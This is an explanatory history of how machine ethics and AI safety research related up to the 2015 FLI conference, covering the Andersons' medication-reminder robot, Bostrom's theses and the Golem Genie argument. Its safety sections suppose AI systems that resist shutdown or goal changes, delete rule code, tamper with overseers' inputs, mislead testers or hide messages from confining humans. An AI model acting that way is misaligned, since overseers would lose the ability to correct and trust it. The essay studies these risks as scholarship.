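# Machine ethics and AI safety around 2015: how far two research programmes merged

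## Machine ethics and AI safety as separate research programmes

Machine ethics is research on enabling computers and robots to take moral considerations into account when they choose actions. Some of its founders called it machine morality or computational morality. AI safety is research on making AI systems, especially very capable ones, do what people intend without causing serious harm. Both fields took shape in the 2000s and deal with the values on which machines act, but they developed largely separately.

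In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for research on robust and beneficial AI. An accompanying document of research priorities put machine ethics and the control of very capable AI under one heading, and a grant programme followed. How much the two fields merged after that depends on how separate they were before.

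### Machine ethics up to 2014

The phrase is older than the field. According to Wikipedia's *Machine ethics*, Mitchell Waldrop seems to have used it first, in a 1987 article in AI Magazine. The timeline that accompanies Anderson and Anderson (2010), in *Robot Be Good*, credits J. Storrs Hall in 2000 instead. Organised work began in 2005, when Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, helped to organise a symposium under AAAI, the main American scholarly society for AI. It brought computer scientists and philosophers together to clarify what the new field was, as Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *The status of machine ethics*, reported. A special issue of the magazine IEEE Intelligent Systems followed in the summer of 2006. Several of the field's founding papers appeared there, among them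 Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*

In their edited collection *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson defined the subject as developing ethics for machines, in contrast to ethics for the people who use them. It includes a procedure inside a care robot for choosing between a patient's wishes and the patient's health, but not a policy on when a hospital may deploy the robot. The motives were partly philosophical. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) gave three reasons for the work: to avert harmful behaviour by increasingly autonomous machines, to make ethical theory more precise, and to solve an old problem within that theory.

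James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, gave the field its most durable vocabulary. Moor (2006), in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, distinguished four kinds of ethical agent:

- An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose use has ethical consequences, such as software that affects privacy or working conditions.
- An implicit ethical agent has safety and reliability built into it as constraints. Cash machines and autopilots are Moor's examples.
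- An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and reasons with them. In the shorter account in Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, such an agent has general rules of conduct that it adjusts or interprets to fit different situations.
- A full ethical agent makes moral judgements across a wide range of situations, as an adult human does, and can usually justify them. Moor associated this kind with consciousness, intentionality and free will.

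Most machine ethicists aimed to build explicit agents. Anderson and Anderson (2007) argued that machines need to represent their principles explicitly. A machine with a principle can cite it to justify its actions and apply it in situations its programmers did not foresee. The Andersons also distinguished doing the right thing from being morally responsible for it. Responsibility may well require consciousness and free will, but in their view a machine can pick the right action and give an acceptable reason for it without either.

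Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, holds that the weaker "agents" in Moor's typology are not agents at all. This objection calls into question the term "artificial moral agent", which usually refers to a machine whose own decision procedure represents or responds to moral considerations. It matters less for the engineering, because a care robot still has to act in one way or another. The typology has lasted, and Czyszczoń (2025) still thought it worth testing against the European Union's AI Act.

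### Wallach and Allen's map of the field

The first book to map this research as a whole was *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* (2009), by Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, and the philosopher Colin Allen. Its central chart, which Wallach later explained in the Future of Life Institute interview *Machine Ethics and AI Governance with Wendell Wallach* (2019), has two axes. One measures autonomy, meaning how much a machine does without human direction, and the other measures sensitivity to ethical considerations. A hammer is at zero on both. A thermostat is slightly higher because it responds to one feature of its surroundings without human help.

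A machine can be high on one axis and low on the other. An autopilot has a good deal of autonomy and almost no ethical sensitivity, while a program that advises doctors on ethical dilemmas may have the reverse. Wallach and Allen worried that engineers would keep increasing machines' autonomy without increasing their ethical sensitivity.

Wallach and Allen drew three levels across this space. Operational morality covers machines whose designers can anticipate nearly every situation and program the response, so the moral thinking stays with the designers. Functional morality begins where designers can no longer do that and the machine needs ethical subroutines of its own. Full moral agency lies at the far corner of the space. The levels resemble Moor's implicit, explicit and full agents, but Moor sorted machines by how they represent ethics, while Wallach and Allen sorted them by how much their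 designers can foresee.

The book also classified the ways of building such machines. A top-down approach starts from a stated moral theory and turns it into a procedure. The Andersons' early program JEREMY did this with Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most net pleasure. For each person affected, a user rated the pleasure from 2 down to −2 and its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplied each pair of ratings and added up the results. An act with an even chance of great pleasure for one person (2 × 0.5) and a high chance of mild displeasure for another (−1 × 0.8) scores +0.2. Anderson and colleagues gave up on this theory because most ethicists think it permits too much, such as killing one person to save five.

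A bottom-up approach has the machine learn from experience or examples without starting from a theory. Marcello Guarini proposed in 2006 to train neural networks on cases that people had already judged. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki had proposed a year earlier to mine the web for what people have considered acceptable. Hybrid approaches combine stated principles with learning. (Usage varies in later work: Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, call training "top-down" and constraint by predefined rules "bottom-up", the reverse of Wallach and Allen's sense.)

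### A worked system: the Andersons' medication reminder

The best-documented early system is a hybrid that starts from W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties. These duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, hold unless a stronger one overrides them. Ross left conflicts between them to intuition. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, published in Philosophy Now, the Andersons say the need for a rule to settle such conflicts was a major reason their team's ethicist took up machine ethics.

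They began with MedEthEx, a program that advises on one dilemma. A competent adult patient refuses a recommended treatment, and the health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are to prevent harm (nonmaleficence), do good (beneficence) and respect the patient's autonomy. An expert scores each action on each duty, from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (maximal satisfaction). Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting scores +2 on autonomy if the worker believes the refusal is fully autonomous, meaning informed and free of outside pressure and distorting fears, and +1 if not.

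Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four cases. The scores below are for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order, and the gap is the correct action's score minus the other action's score.

| Case | Try again | Accept | Correct action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuses a life-saving antibiotic on long-held religious grounds | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| 2. Refuses a drug for minor symptoms because of a false rumour | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
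| 3. Refuses life-extending chemotherapy, convinced he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| 4. Refuses simple surgery for a facial growth, out of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

Anderson and colleagues rejected giving each duty a fixed weight and adding the weighted scores as too inexpressive, and two of their own cases show why. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be positive weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. Case 3 comes out right only if 2*h* + 2*b* > 2*a*, so *h* + *b* must exceed *a*. Case 1 comes out right only if 3*a* > 4*h* + 4*b*, so *h* + *b* must be less than three quarters of *a*. No positive weights satisfy both, so a fully autonomous refusal works more like a veto than a heavily weighted duty.

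So they used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. The negative examples were the same four cases with the actions swapped. The program produced four clauses. One action is preferred to another if the differences between them meet every minimum in at least one clause.

| Clause generated from | Harm gap | Benefit gap | Autonomy gap |
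|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | any | any | at least 3 |
| Case 2 | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
| Case 3 | at least 1 | any | at least −2 |
| Case 4 | any | at least 3 | at least −2 |

Under the program's rule, the health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate the duty to prevent harm to any degree or severely violate the duty to do good. The dilemma has 18 possible cases, and the rule gave the accepted answer in the 14 that the program had not been trained on. This is a real result, but on a very small scale. The accepted answers came from a bioethics text by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, so the test measured whether the rule matched one body of expert opinion.

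The Andersons then built the rule into a robot that could act on it. The 2010 version ran on Nao, a small humanoid made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics, which could bring a patient medicine, remind the patient to take it, and e-mail an overseer if the patient did not. The overseer, typically a physician, entered the time of the dose, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it and how long that harm would take to occur, and the same two figures for lost benefit. The robot used these to calculate how the duty scores changed over time. In this version of the rule, notifying the overseer replaced trying again.

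In an invented example, missing a dose does serious harm after four hours and has no other effect, and the scores move in whole steps. At two hours, notifying scores +1 on harm and not notifying scores −1, a gap of 2. The autonomy gap is −2. The clause from case 3 requires a harm gap of at least 1, so the robot sends the e-mail. Now suppose the drug prevents no harm and only does the patient a lot of good. At two hours the benefit gap is also 2, but the clause from case 4 requires 3, so the robot waits until the fourth hour, when the gap reaches 4. These clauses rank the duty to prevent harm above the duty to do good, as Ross did.

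The rule that Anderson and Anderson published for the Nao robot no longer includes a condition about whether the patient's refusal is fully autonomous, and the physician enters nothing about the patient's reasons for refusing. As worded, the rule would have the robot report the religious patient whom MedEthEx would leave alone.

The Andersons believed Nao was the first robot to rely on an ethical principle to determine its actions. Years later, Winfield and colleagues found only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in constrained laboratory settings and far from practical use.

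### AI safety up to 2014

AI safety research started with superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, coined the term Friendly AI for a superintelligent system whose goals are reliably good for humanity. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The other main centre was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005.

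Yudkowsky and Bostrom took seriously the possibility that an AI able to improve its own design could quickly go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People might then get only one chance to give it the right goals. Bostrom made this case in the paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and the book *Superintelligence* (2014). His case rests on two claims.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. That skill does not determine which ends to pursue, so a system could be brilliant at making paperclips and have no other aim. Some philosophers object that a sufficiently rational being would recognise moral truths and be moved by them. Bostrom answers that even if full rationality in that sense did bring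 morality with it, a system could have the planning skill without it, and the planning skill is what makes the system dangerous. The thesis concerns only what is possible and does not predict which goals engineers are likely to produce.

The worry rests more on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so very different systems would tend to share them. A system whose goal is to make paperclips can't make any more once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that even without a survival instinct. It has similar reasons to resist changes to its goal, improve its own abilities, and acquire energy, materials and money. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The argument is strongest for a system that plans far ahead towards an open-ended goal, and weaker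 for one with a narrow task and a short horizon, which would gain little from extra resources. How much of future AI would fit the first description was disputed, and still is.

Together the claims imply that a superintelligence would not be safe by default, and that its builders would have to get its goals right. Bostrom's examples show why the goals are hard to state. A superintelligence told to make people smile could do so by paralysing their facial muscles into a permanent grin. If its builders forbade that, some other unwanted method would remain, because a short instruction leaves out most of what people care about and a powerful optimiser is good at finding the omissions.

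One response was value learning, in which the system infers what people value from data or behaviour. Yudkowsky's more ambitious 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have an AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and act on the points where those wishes agree. Nobody knew how to implement it. MIRI's technical work in these years focused on mathematical groundwork, such as how an agent could trust a successor it had designed. From about 2014 more researchers began to use the term "value alignment" for the general aim of making an AI system's objectives agree with human values.

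### How the programmes differed

| | Machine ethics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | How can a machine take moral considerations into account when it chooses? | How can people make sure that a system more capable than they are has good goals and stays under control? |
| Machine assumed | A robot or program of limited ability in a known setting, improving step by step | A superintelligence, perhaps one that arrives quickly |
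| Home disciplines | Moral philosophy and computer science, mostly in universities | Philosophy, decision theory and mathematical logic, mostly in a few independent or specialised institutes |
| Standard of success | Competent judges accept the machine's choices, and it can give a reason for them | No catastrophe, even where people can no longer check or correct the system |

The two programmes assumed different kinds of machine, which explains most of their other differences. MedEthEx only has to rank two actions that its designers wrote down, and ethicists can inspect the ranking. Winfield and colleagues report that the Andersons later had a panel of five ethicists judge the choices of a successor system, GenEth, and found between 75 and 100 per cent agreement. A superintelligent planner would generate its own options, and the danger lies in those that nobody thought to list. If such a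 planner were given the reminder robot's scores to maximise, it might do best by tampering with the physician's entries. Agreement with a panel on sample cases would be poor evidence of how it would behave, particularly if a single failure could be irreversible.

Still, the two questions overlap. A machine far enough along Wallach and Allen's autonomy axis is the kind of system that worried Bostrom, and anyone who wants to give a superintelligence good goals needs some account of what good goals are.

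### Five tests of merger

Fields can merge in some respects but not in others. Five tests distinguish these respects, and for each test some evidence matters more than the rest.

1. A shared label. People place both kinds of work under one name, such as "beneficial AI" or "value alignment". This is weak evidence alone, because a funder or the writer of a survey can do it without any researcher changing what they work on.
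2. Shared meetings and money. Machine ethicists and AI safety researchers attend the same workshops and draw on the same grants. A project that employs both counts for more than two separate projects with the same funder.
3. People who work in both. A machine ethicist who comments on superintelligence in a closing chapter has shown interest. One who publishes research on the control of very capable systems, or an AI safety researcher who builds a system for moral decisions, has crossed over.
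4. Shared problems and methods. Researchers from both sides attack the same technical problem with the same tools. An example would be a project that uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour, to teach a machine a moral constraint.
5. Mutual citation. Each side's papers draw on the other's results. Citation in one direction only is borrowing, and a reference in an introductory list of related work shows that an author knew of the other field without showing that the author used it.

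## What each field said about the other, 2008–2014

### Friendly AI in *Moral Machines*

Wallach and Allen counted Friendly AI as part of their subject from the start. In a December 2008 talk about their book *Moral Machines*, published as Wallach (2010), Wallach listed friendly AI among the names for the field, along with machine ethics, machine morality, artificial ethics, computational ethics and robo-ethics. His biography in the booklet for FLI's January 2015 conference also includes friendly AI among the names. From the Friendly AI side, the blogger Michael Anissimov called *Moral Machines* the first published book exclusively about Friendly AI. In the Foresight Institute's *First machine ethics book*, J. Storrs Hall corrected only the claim that it was first, because his own *Beyond AI* had come out in 2007.

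So the shared label is about six years older than the open letter, and it covered little shared work. Wallach described most of *Moral Machines* as dealing with how to make ethics computable with existing or near-future technology. One of the three sections in the last chapter covers superintelligence. Wallach and Allen open that chapter by remarking that there are very few articles on building moral faculties into machines compared with the amount of writing on speculative futures. In the talk, Wallach twice asked how anyone expected to get from present technology to the human-level or superhuman AI that others predicted.

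In a 2009 blog review of Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines*, Bayesian Investor called the book complacent about superhuman AI. Wallach and Allen mention an argument that any AI would value humans because their diverse ideas would help it search for new ones. The reviewer asked what would stop an AI from tampering with human minds to make them more diverse. Wallach and Allen also wondered whether advocates of Friendly AI were trying to calm fears about AI, but the reviewer had seen those advocates work fairly consistently to alarm AI researchers.

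Allen and Wallach answered the charge of neglect in a chapter for the collection *Robot Ethics*. The post *Allen & Wallach on Friendly AI*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes their reply. They now described machine ethicists and "singularitarians" as two groups that had formed around different expectations of how capable machines would become in the next few decades. They wrote that a method for keeping an advanced system's goals stable would obviously be valuable for artificial moral agents, but that nobody knew whether anyone would find one or what other technology it would need first. They thought it equally speculative to discuss machine learning for moral decisions before the learning methods existed. But they saw more projects that could lead the two groups to work together, and they encouraged collaboration.

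### Four assumptions that a superintelligence would break

Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton made an early criticism from the safety side in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (2009), a three-page paper for a conference on computing and philosophy in Tokyo. They wrote it as visiting fellows of Yudkowsky's institute. They granted that machine ethicists' working assumptions described the near future well, but objected that four of these assumptions make the design problem much easier and could all fail for a machine of human ability or above.

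| Assumption in machine ethics | What a superintelligence might do | What its designers would then need |
|---|---|---|
| People design the machine, and it cannot alter its own architecture | Rewrite itself | Goals that the machine does not want to replace with others |
| People are more powerful than the machine, so they can make cooperation worth its while | Impose its preferences by force | A machine that wants the same outcomes as humanity for their own sake |
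| Designers can test the machine in surroundings much like those where it will work | Gain knowledge, abilities and incentives that it lacked in the tests | Motives that stay harmless as all of these change |
| Development goes in small steps under human supervision | Improve in sudden large jumps | The right goals already in place when a jump comes |

All four assumptions hold for the Andersons' medication reminder. The robot cannot rewrite its rule, people can switch it off, its designers can check every case of the dilemma behind the rule, and only they can improve the robot.

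Shulman and colleagues borrowed the writer Gary Drescher's distinction between situation-action machines and choice machines. A situation-action machine has rules that tie actions to stimuli, so its goals are only implicit in the rules, and it copes badly with anything new. A choice machine has a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and it picks the action with the highest expected number, so it can work out what to do in situations its designers never considered. They thought that most discussion in machine ethics relied on stable surroundings to supply part of a machine's goals. A superintelligence could not rely on such surroundings, in their view, so it would have to be close to a choice machine, with values that fully reflect humanity's.

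This makes mistakes in the values more harmful. A situation-action machine with a bad rule does harm when something triggers the rule, while a choice machine with a bad utility function searches for ways to fulfil it. One reason Shulman and colleagues gave to expect such mistakes is that people have little introspective access to the causes of their moral intuitions. In a second paper for the same conference, *Which consequentialism?*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) examined theories that judge acts by their outcomes and found many "free variables" on which intuitions conflict. For instance, a machine told to maximise welfare must also be told whether to count the total or the average. They concluded that machine ethics could not fully succeed without moral psychology.

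They also argued for starting early, though they gave no date for superintelligence. Anyone with enough hardware can copy software, so one superintelligent program could soon become billions of AI researchers, each speeding up the next advance. Safety might then become urgent before anyone expected it to. They asked machine ethicists to extend their field by investigating the problem in greater depth, but did not tell them to stop their existing work.

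### The Golem Genie

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm examined the moral theories themselves. Luke Muehlhauser was then executive director of the Singularity Institute. The chapter appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, co-edited by James Moor, who had distinguished the four kinds of ethical agent.

Muehlhauser and Helm use the term "machine superoptimizer" and avoid the word "intelligence", because people tend to assume that intelligent beings have other good qualities. Hall had suggested that machines might be more moral than people, partly because criminality falls as IQ rises. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that a machine's abilities have little to do with IQ, or with the human minds and societies that might explain the correlation. Their superoptimizer is very good at achieving its goals but, in line with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, need not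 be honest, modest or open to moral argument.

Their thought experiment goes as follows. An unstoppably powerful genie appears and announces that it will return in fifty years. You must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe for ever. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. Muehlhauser and Helm call it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as it is told. It has two important properties:

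- Superpower: it achieves its goals by very efficient methods that people do not expect.
- Literalness: it recognises only precise specifications and has none of the common sense with which people fill the gaps in an instruction.

Philosophers have found cases in which each well-known moral theory gives a repugnant answer. In a seminar, such a case counts as an objection to the theory, but the genie would act on the repugnant answer. Muehlhauser and Helm then replace the genie with a superoptimizer and try out several theories as its goal.

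They begin with hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory behind the Andersons' program JEREMY. The designers first have to define pleasure. If the designers follow neuroscientists who describe it as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation, the machine could apply the maximum gloss to everything people feel, or alter their brains so that they feel it while lying motionless. If the designers define pleasure more broadly, as any reward signal in any mind, the machine could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its signal at its maximum. A machine that has to minimise suffering would probably kill everyone painlessly.

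A machine given the goal of satisfying human desires would face two difficulties, although this goal looks safer because it seems to leave the choice to people. One person's preferences are often inconsistent, so no possible world would satisfy them all, and different people's preferences conflict. The machine could remove both difficulties by rewiring everyone to want only to lie on the ground, which would also be easier than running a utopia that serves people's current desires.

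Muehlhauser and Helm consider two places to put rules that forbid certain actions. A rule outside the machine's goals is an obstacle to those goals, so the machine has a reason to delete the code that contains it, or to build another machine without it. If the rule is part of the goals, the designers have to define its terms. "Do not harm humans" needs a definition of harm, and a definition in terms of pain in the brain has the same problem as the definition of pleasure.

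They think bottom-up learning is unsafe too. A machine may learn a principle that fits its training and test cases only by coincidence, and a superintelligence would produce situations unlike either. They illustrate this with a story about a neural network that the army trained to spot tanks in photographs, but which had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Yudkowsky tells the same story in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), in the same collection, but notes that it may be apocryphal because he could find no first-hand report. He adds that such failures are still a serious practical problem with neural networks.

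Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge that they cannot show every moral theory would fail. They list thirteen they had no space to examine and invite readers to test them. One of these is Ross's theory of prima facie duties, for which they cite the Andersons' work, so they did not test the best-documented system in machine ethics. The Andersons' duty scores would probably also fail as a superoptimizer's goal, but the Andersons had not proposed using them that way.

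### Extrapolating human values

Muehlhauser and Helm's own proposal starts from evidence that people do not know their values well. In one experiment, men chose the more attractive of two faces from photographs, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Few noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. People also have desires about their desires, such as wanting cake but wishing they did not.

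They therefore suggest that a machine should act on the values people would have if they knew more and had the desires they wanted to have. Philosophers call accounts of this kind ideal preference theories, and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is one of them. This approach would not permanently tie the machine to the morality of the year it was built. Reflection might also remove contradictions within one person's preferences and bring different people's values closer together.

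Most of the difficulties remain, as Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge. They ask whose values the machine should extrapolate, by what procedure, whether the results would converge, and whether any computer could do the calculation. An extrapolation procedure is also a specification, and a machine that followed it literally would carry out its errors, just as it would carry out an instruction to maximise pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm nearly raise this objection when they ask how well human values would survive an imperfect extrapolation.

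Muehlhauser and Helm did propose one concrete line of research. The brain appears to have a "model-free" valuation system, which repeats what worked before, and a "model-based" one, which deliberates about outcomes. An existing algorithm could learn a utility function from a person's inconsistent choices by treating the inconsistencies as random errors. They suggested treating the inconsistencies instead as the influence of the model-free system, which might uncover a more consistent set of values in the model-based one. This resembles inverse reinforcement learning. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard was more hopeful. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he called a related paper, which cited Muehlhauser and Helm on the difficulty of specifying values, too pessimistic about machines learning what humans value.

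### Safety engineering instead of machine ethics

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, also thought that nobody could write down human values correctly, but he concluded that designers should stop trying to build moral machines. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach* (2013), he wrote that most papers in the field only repeat that machine ethics is needed and dispute which moral code to install. He argued that no code could satisfy everyone, because ethical norms differ between people, and that a machine that matched human moral behaviour would do some of the immoral things that humans do. He wanted machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding" instead.

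Laws also differ between people, so moral disagreement is a problem for Yampolskiy's alternative too. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who answers that people with different values can still trade and settle disputes under a law they all accept. Someone choosing a country to retire to, for example, mostly cares whether its inhabitants will respect a newcomer's property. This requires less agreement than a complete moral code, but it works only if machines far more capable than people keep obeying the law. Shulman and colleagues had already questioned whether people could count on that.

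Yampolskiy's practical proposal is to confine the AI and ask it only "safe questions", which people could answer without its help. In his example, a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer that look equally promising, each of which takes three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the AI which to try first. The answer is a single bit, so it has hardly any room for a hidden message. If exactly one of the cures works, the scientist will have it in three years if the answer is right and in six if it is wrong. Choosing by coin toss would take four and a half years on average, so even an AI that always lied would add only a year and a half to that. The question is safe because the possible damage is limited, but the benefit is limited too, and the method is no use for a care robot, which has to act.

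He set researchers the long-term challenge of building a self-improving system in which every generation produces a proof of its own safety that outsiders can check. He admitted that some thought this impossible, since one bug would void every guarantee. He therefore wanted review boards, like those for medical research, that could restrict work likely to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve problems of any kind.

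In an interview with Muehlhauser, Yampolskiy objected to machine ethicists' aims. He thought they wanted to build an artificial ethicist to judge people, and that people could never take back that power once they gave it to a machine. He preferred to treat an AI system as a product. A military drone may find possible targets on its own, for example, but a human should decide whether to fire. Muehlhauser saw the two approaches as complementary. He said safety engineering might be enough for the limited AI of the time, but constraints would not hold a fully autonomous general intelligence, which would have to want what people want. Yampolskiy answered that no fully autonomous machine could ever be safe and that nobody should build one, though he expected that somebody would. When Muehlhauser asked whether this left any winning option, Yampolskiy said he saw none that was permanent and completely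 safe.

Yampolskiy's objection fits Moor's full ethical agents, which he mentions by name, much better than the explicit agents that most machine ethicists were trying to build. The Andersons' robot notifies a physician and leaves the next step to a human, much like Yampolskiy's drone. He also softened the contrast himself in *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014), which called for systems with "human-friendly values that they provably retain" as they improve themselves. Proving that a machine will keep its values helps only if the values are good, so this version of safety engineering needs an answer to the question machine ethicists were asking.

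Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI and society, took a more moderate view in *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014). He accepted that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations, but denied that it can guarantee such behaviour. He traced the limits to the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of any agent and the complexity of the world. The medication reminder can illustrate all three. Its duties conflict, so any choice may violate one of them. It has time to consider only a few facts about the patient, and the physician who supplies those facts may be wrong. Brundage added that even a complete technical solution would not ensure good results for society. For example, giving a reminder robot flawless ethics would not determine which patients get one or what happens to the nurses it replaces.

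Brundage's argument is harder to dismiss than Yampolskiy's because it applies to bounded machines as well as superintelligent ones. It also makes a weaker claim, that ethical behaviour in machines cannot be guaranteed. Doctors and judges cannot guarantee it either, and a machine that behaves well more often than its alternatives is still worth having unless a single failure would be irreversible.

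### How far the main argument reaches

The Golem Genie argument depends on three conditions: the machine has a stated moral theory as its only goal, it can find and carry out options nobody has considered, and nobody can correct it afterwards. If all three hold, any gap in the theory is likely to lead to disaster, and the record of moral philosophy gives good reason to expect gaps. If any one of them fails, the conclusion is much weaker.

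A little algebra shows how much the second condition matters. Let *V*(*x*) be how good option *x* really is, and *U*(*x*) the score that a moral theory gives it. Suppose the designers have checked a short list of options and found that the score is never wrong by more than *e*. The machine picks *x*, the option on the list with the highest score, while the best option is really *y*. Then:

*V*(*x*) ≥ *U*(*x*) − *e* ≥ *U*(*y*) − *e* ≥ *V*(*y*) − 2*e*

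If a theory's score for each option on a list is off by at most *e*, a machine that picks the highest-scoring option ends up at most 2*e* worse than the best one, so an imperfect theory does limited damage. This limit doesn't apply to a machine that invents its own options, because nobody has checked how the theory scores them. Choosing the highest score also favours options that the theory overrates. For example, a theory that scores options by pleasure would rate a universe full of tiny minds in constant bliss extremely highly, even though such a universe has little of what people value.

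So the argument refutes using a fixed moral theory as the sole goal of a very powerful system, but most machine ethics is unaffected. Muehlhauser and Helm did not claim more than that. They presented ideal preference theories as a route to a machine ethics suitable for superintelligence, so they used the field's name for their own project. Yampolskiy did reject machine ethics outright, but to do so he needed separate objections about moral disagreement and the power to judge people.

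Machine ethicists could reply that they had been designing bounded systems all along. In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen (2009) wanted to improve on software that was "ethically blind", with no explicit moral reasoning. They aimed to guide "the engineering task of designing AMAs", or artificial moral agents (quoted in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*). Many of the proposed designs were also hybrids. The Andersons' rule sets several minimum scores, so the robot has no single quantity to push to an extreme. Muehlhauser and Helm's argument about rules outside the goals does not apply either, because the robot has no separate goal for the rule to obstruct.

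Colin Allen extended this argument in his printed reply to Yudkowsky. He wrote that engineers modify existing designs in cycles of testing and refinement, rather than choosing a target and searching all possible designs for one that hits it. The risks of superhuman AI would therefore depend on how it was developed. A system that reasons explicitly from stated principles would fail in different ways from one that has learned its behaviour implicitly, and a descendant of self-driving cars might be dangerous in different ways from a descendant of military robots. Allen compared Yudkowsky's general warnings to the advice to buy low and sell high, which is correct but doesn't help anyone make a decision.

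The reply works for the machines that machine ethicists were building, but it does not answer Shulman and colleagues, who had asked what happens when the bounds disappear. In the LessWrong discussion of Allen and Wallach's chapter, one commenter suggested building an AI of less than human intelligence first and studying it. Another answered that lessons from it might not carry over to a smarter system, that it is hard to tell how intelligent a program is without running it, and that a program that was too clever could mislead its testers. The disagreement depends on whether AI would advance gradually enough for people to find and correct mistakes along the way, which in 2014 could only be forecast. If it would, hybrid systems with human overseers are early versions of what a superintelligence will need, but if ability could jump, people can learn very little about those needs from a successful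 medication reminder.

### Citations by 2014

Safety researchers cited machine ethicists more than their separate institutions might suggest. Six of the nineteen references in Shulman and colleagues' paper are to work on machine or robot ethics, not counting Hall's book. Muehlhauser and Helm cite Moor, the Andersons, Wallach and Allen, Guarini, Rzepka and Araki, and several others. They usually do so to describe an approach they then reject, but they also cite a machine ethics paper to support their claim that a safe goal system has to be explicit, which the Andersons also believed. Yampolskiy cited the field widely too, and he wanted the experts who screen questions for a confined AI to know the latest developments in machine ethics.

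Yudkowsky was the exception, as none of the fifteen references in his 2012 chapter is a work of machine ethics. Allen pointed out that Yudkowsky cited nothing later than 2004, although others had since published specific architectures for well-behaved autonomous systems, and asked whether Yudkowsky thought any of them was on the right track.

A draft history on LessWrong, *FAI FAQ draft: what is the history of the Friendly AI concept?*, includes the line that Friendly AI researchers "do not regularly cite the machine ethics literature". A commenter wanted the draft to explain why, and suggested that machine ethicists mostly attach a separate ethical module to a finished AI, whereas Friendly AI researchers want ethics to be a working part of the whole system. Some machine ethics designs do use a separate module, but the Andersons' robot used its ethical principle to decide what to do.

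In the other direction, Wallach and Allen discussed Friendly AI in the last chapter of their book and in their reply to critics, and Allen discussed it in his response to Yudkowsky. In all three places they assessed it as a related project but adopted none of its methods. They had little to adopt because, by their own account, the method they would have valued most, a stable goal system for advanced AI, did not yet exist.

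## The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. It invited AI researchers and experts in economics, law and ethics to identify research that could increase AI's benefits and avoid its pitfalls. FLI kept the meeting private until it was over, as the LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI* pointed out. No journalists attended, and nobody could share a participant's remarks without permission. Many speakers later put their slides online, but the discussions stayed private. The open letter came out six days after the conference ended.

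### Who attended

The participants' booklet, the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), contains 77 biographies. The table below counts each person once. The second row covers people who worked for or had co-founded FLI, MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute or Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

| Field | People |
|---|---|
| AI and computer science, in universities and companies | 28 |
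| The four institutes that work on AI safety and existential risk | 20 |
| Economics and business research | 5 |
| Psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science | 4 |
| Law and public policy | 4 |
| Ethics and philosophy outside the four institutes | 3 |
| Investors, entrepreneurs, other scientists and everyone else | 13 |

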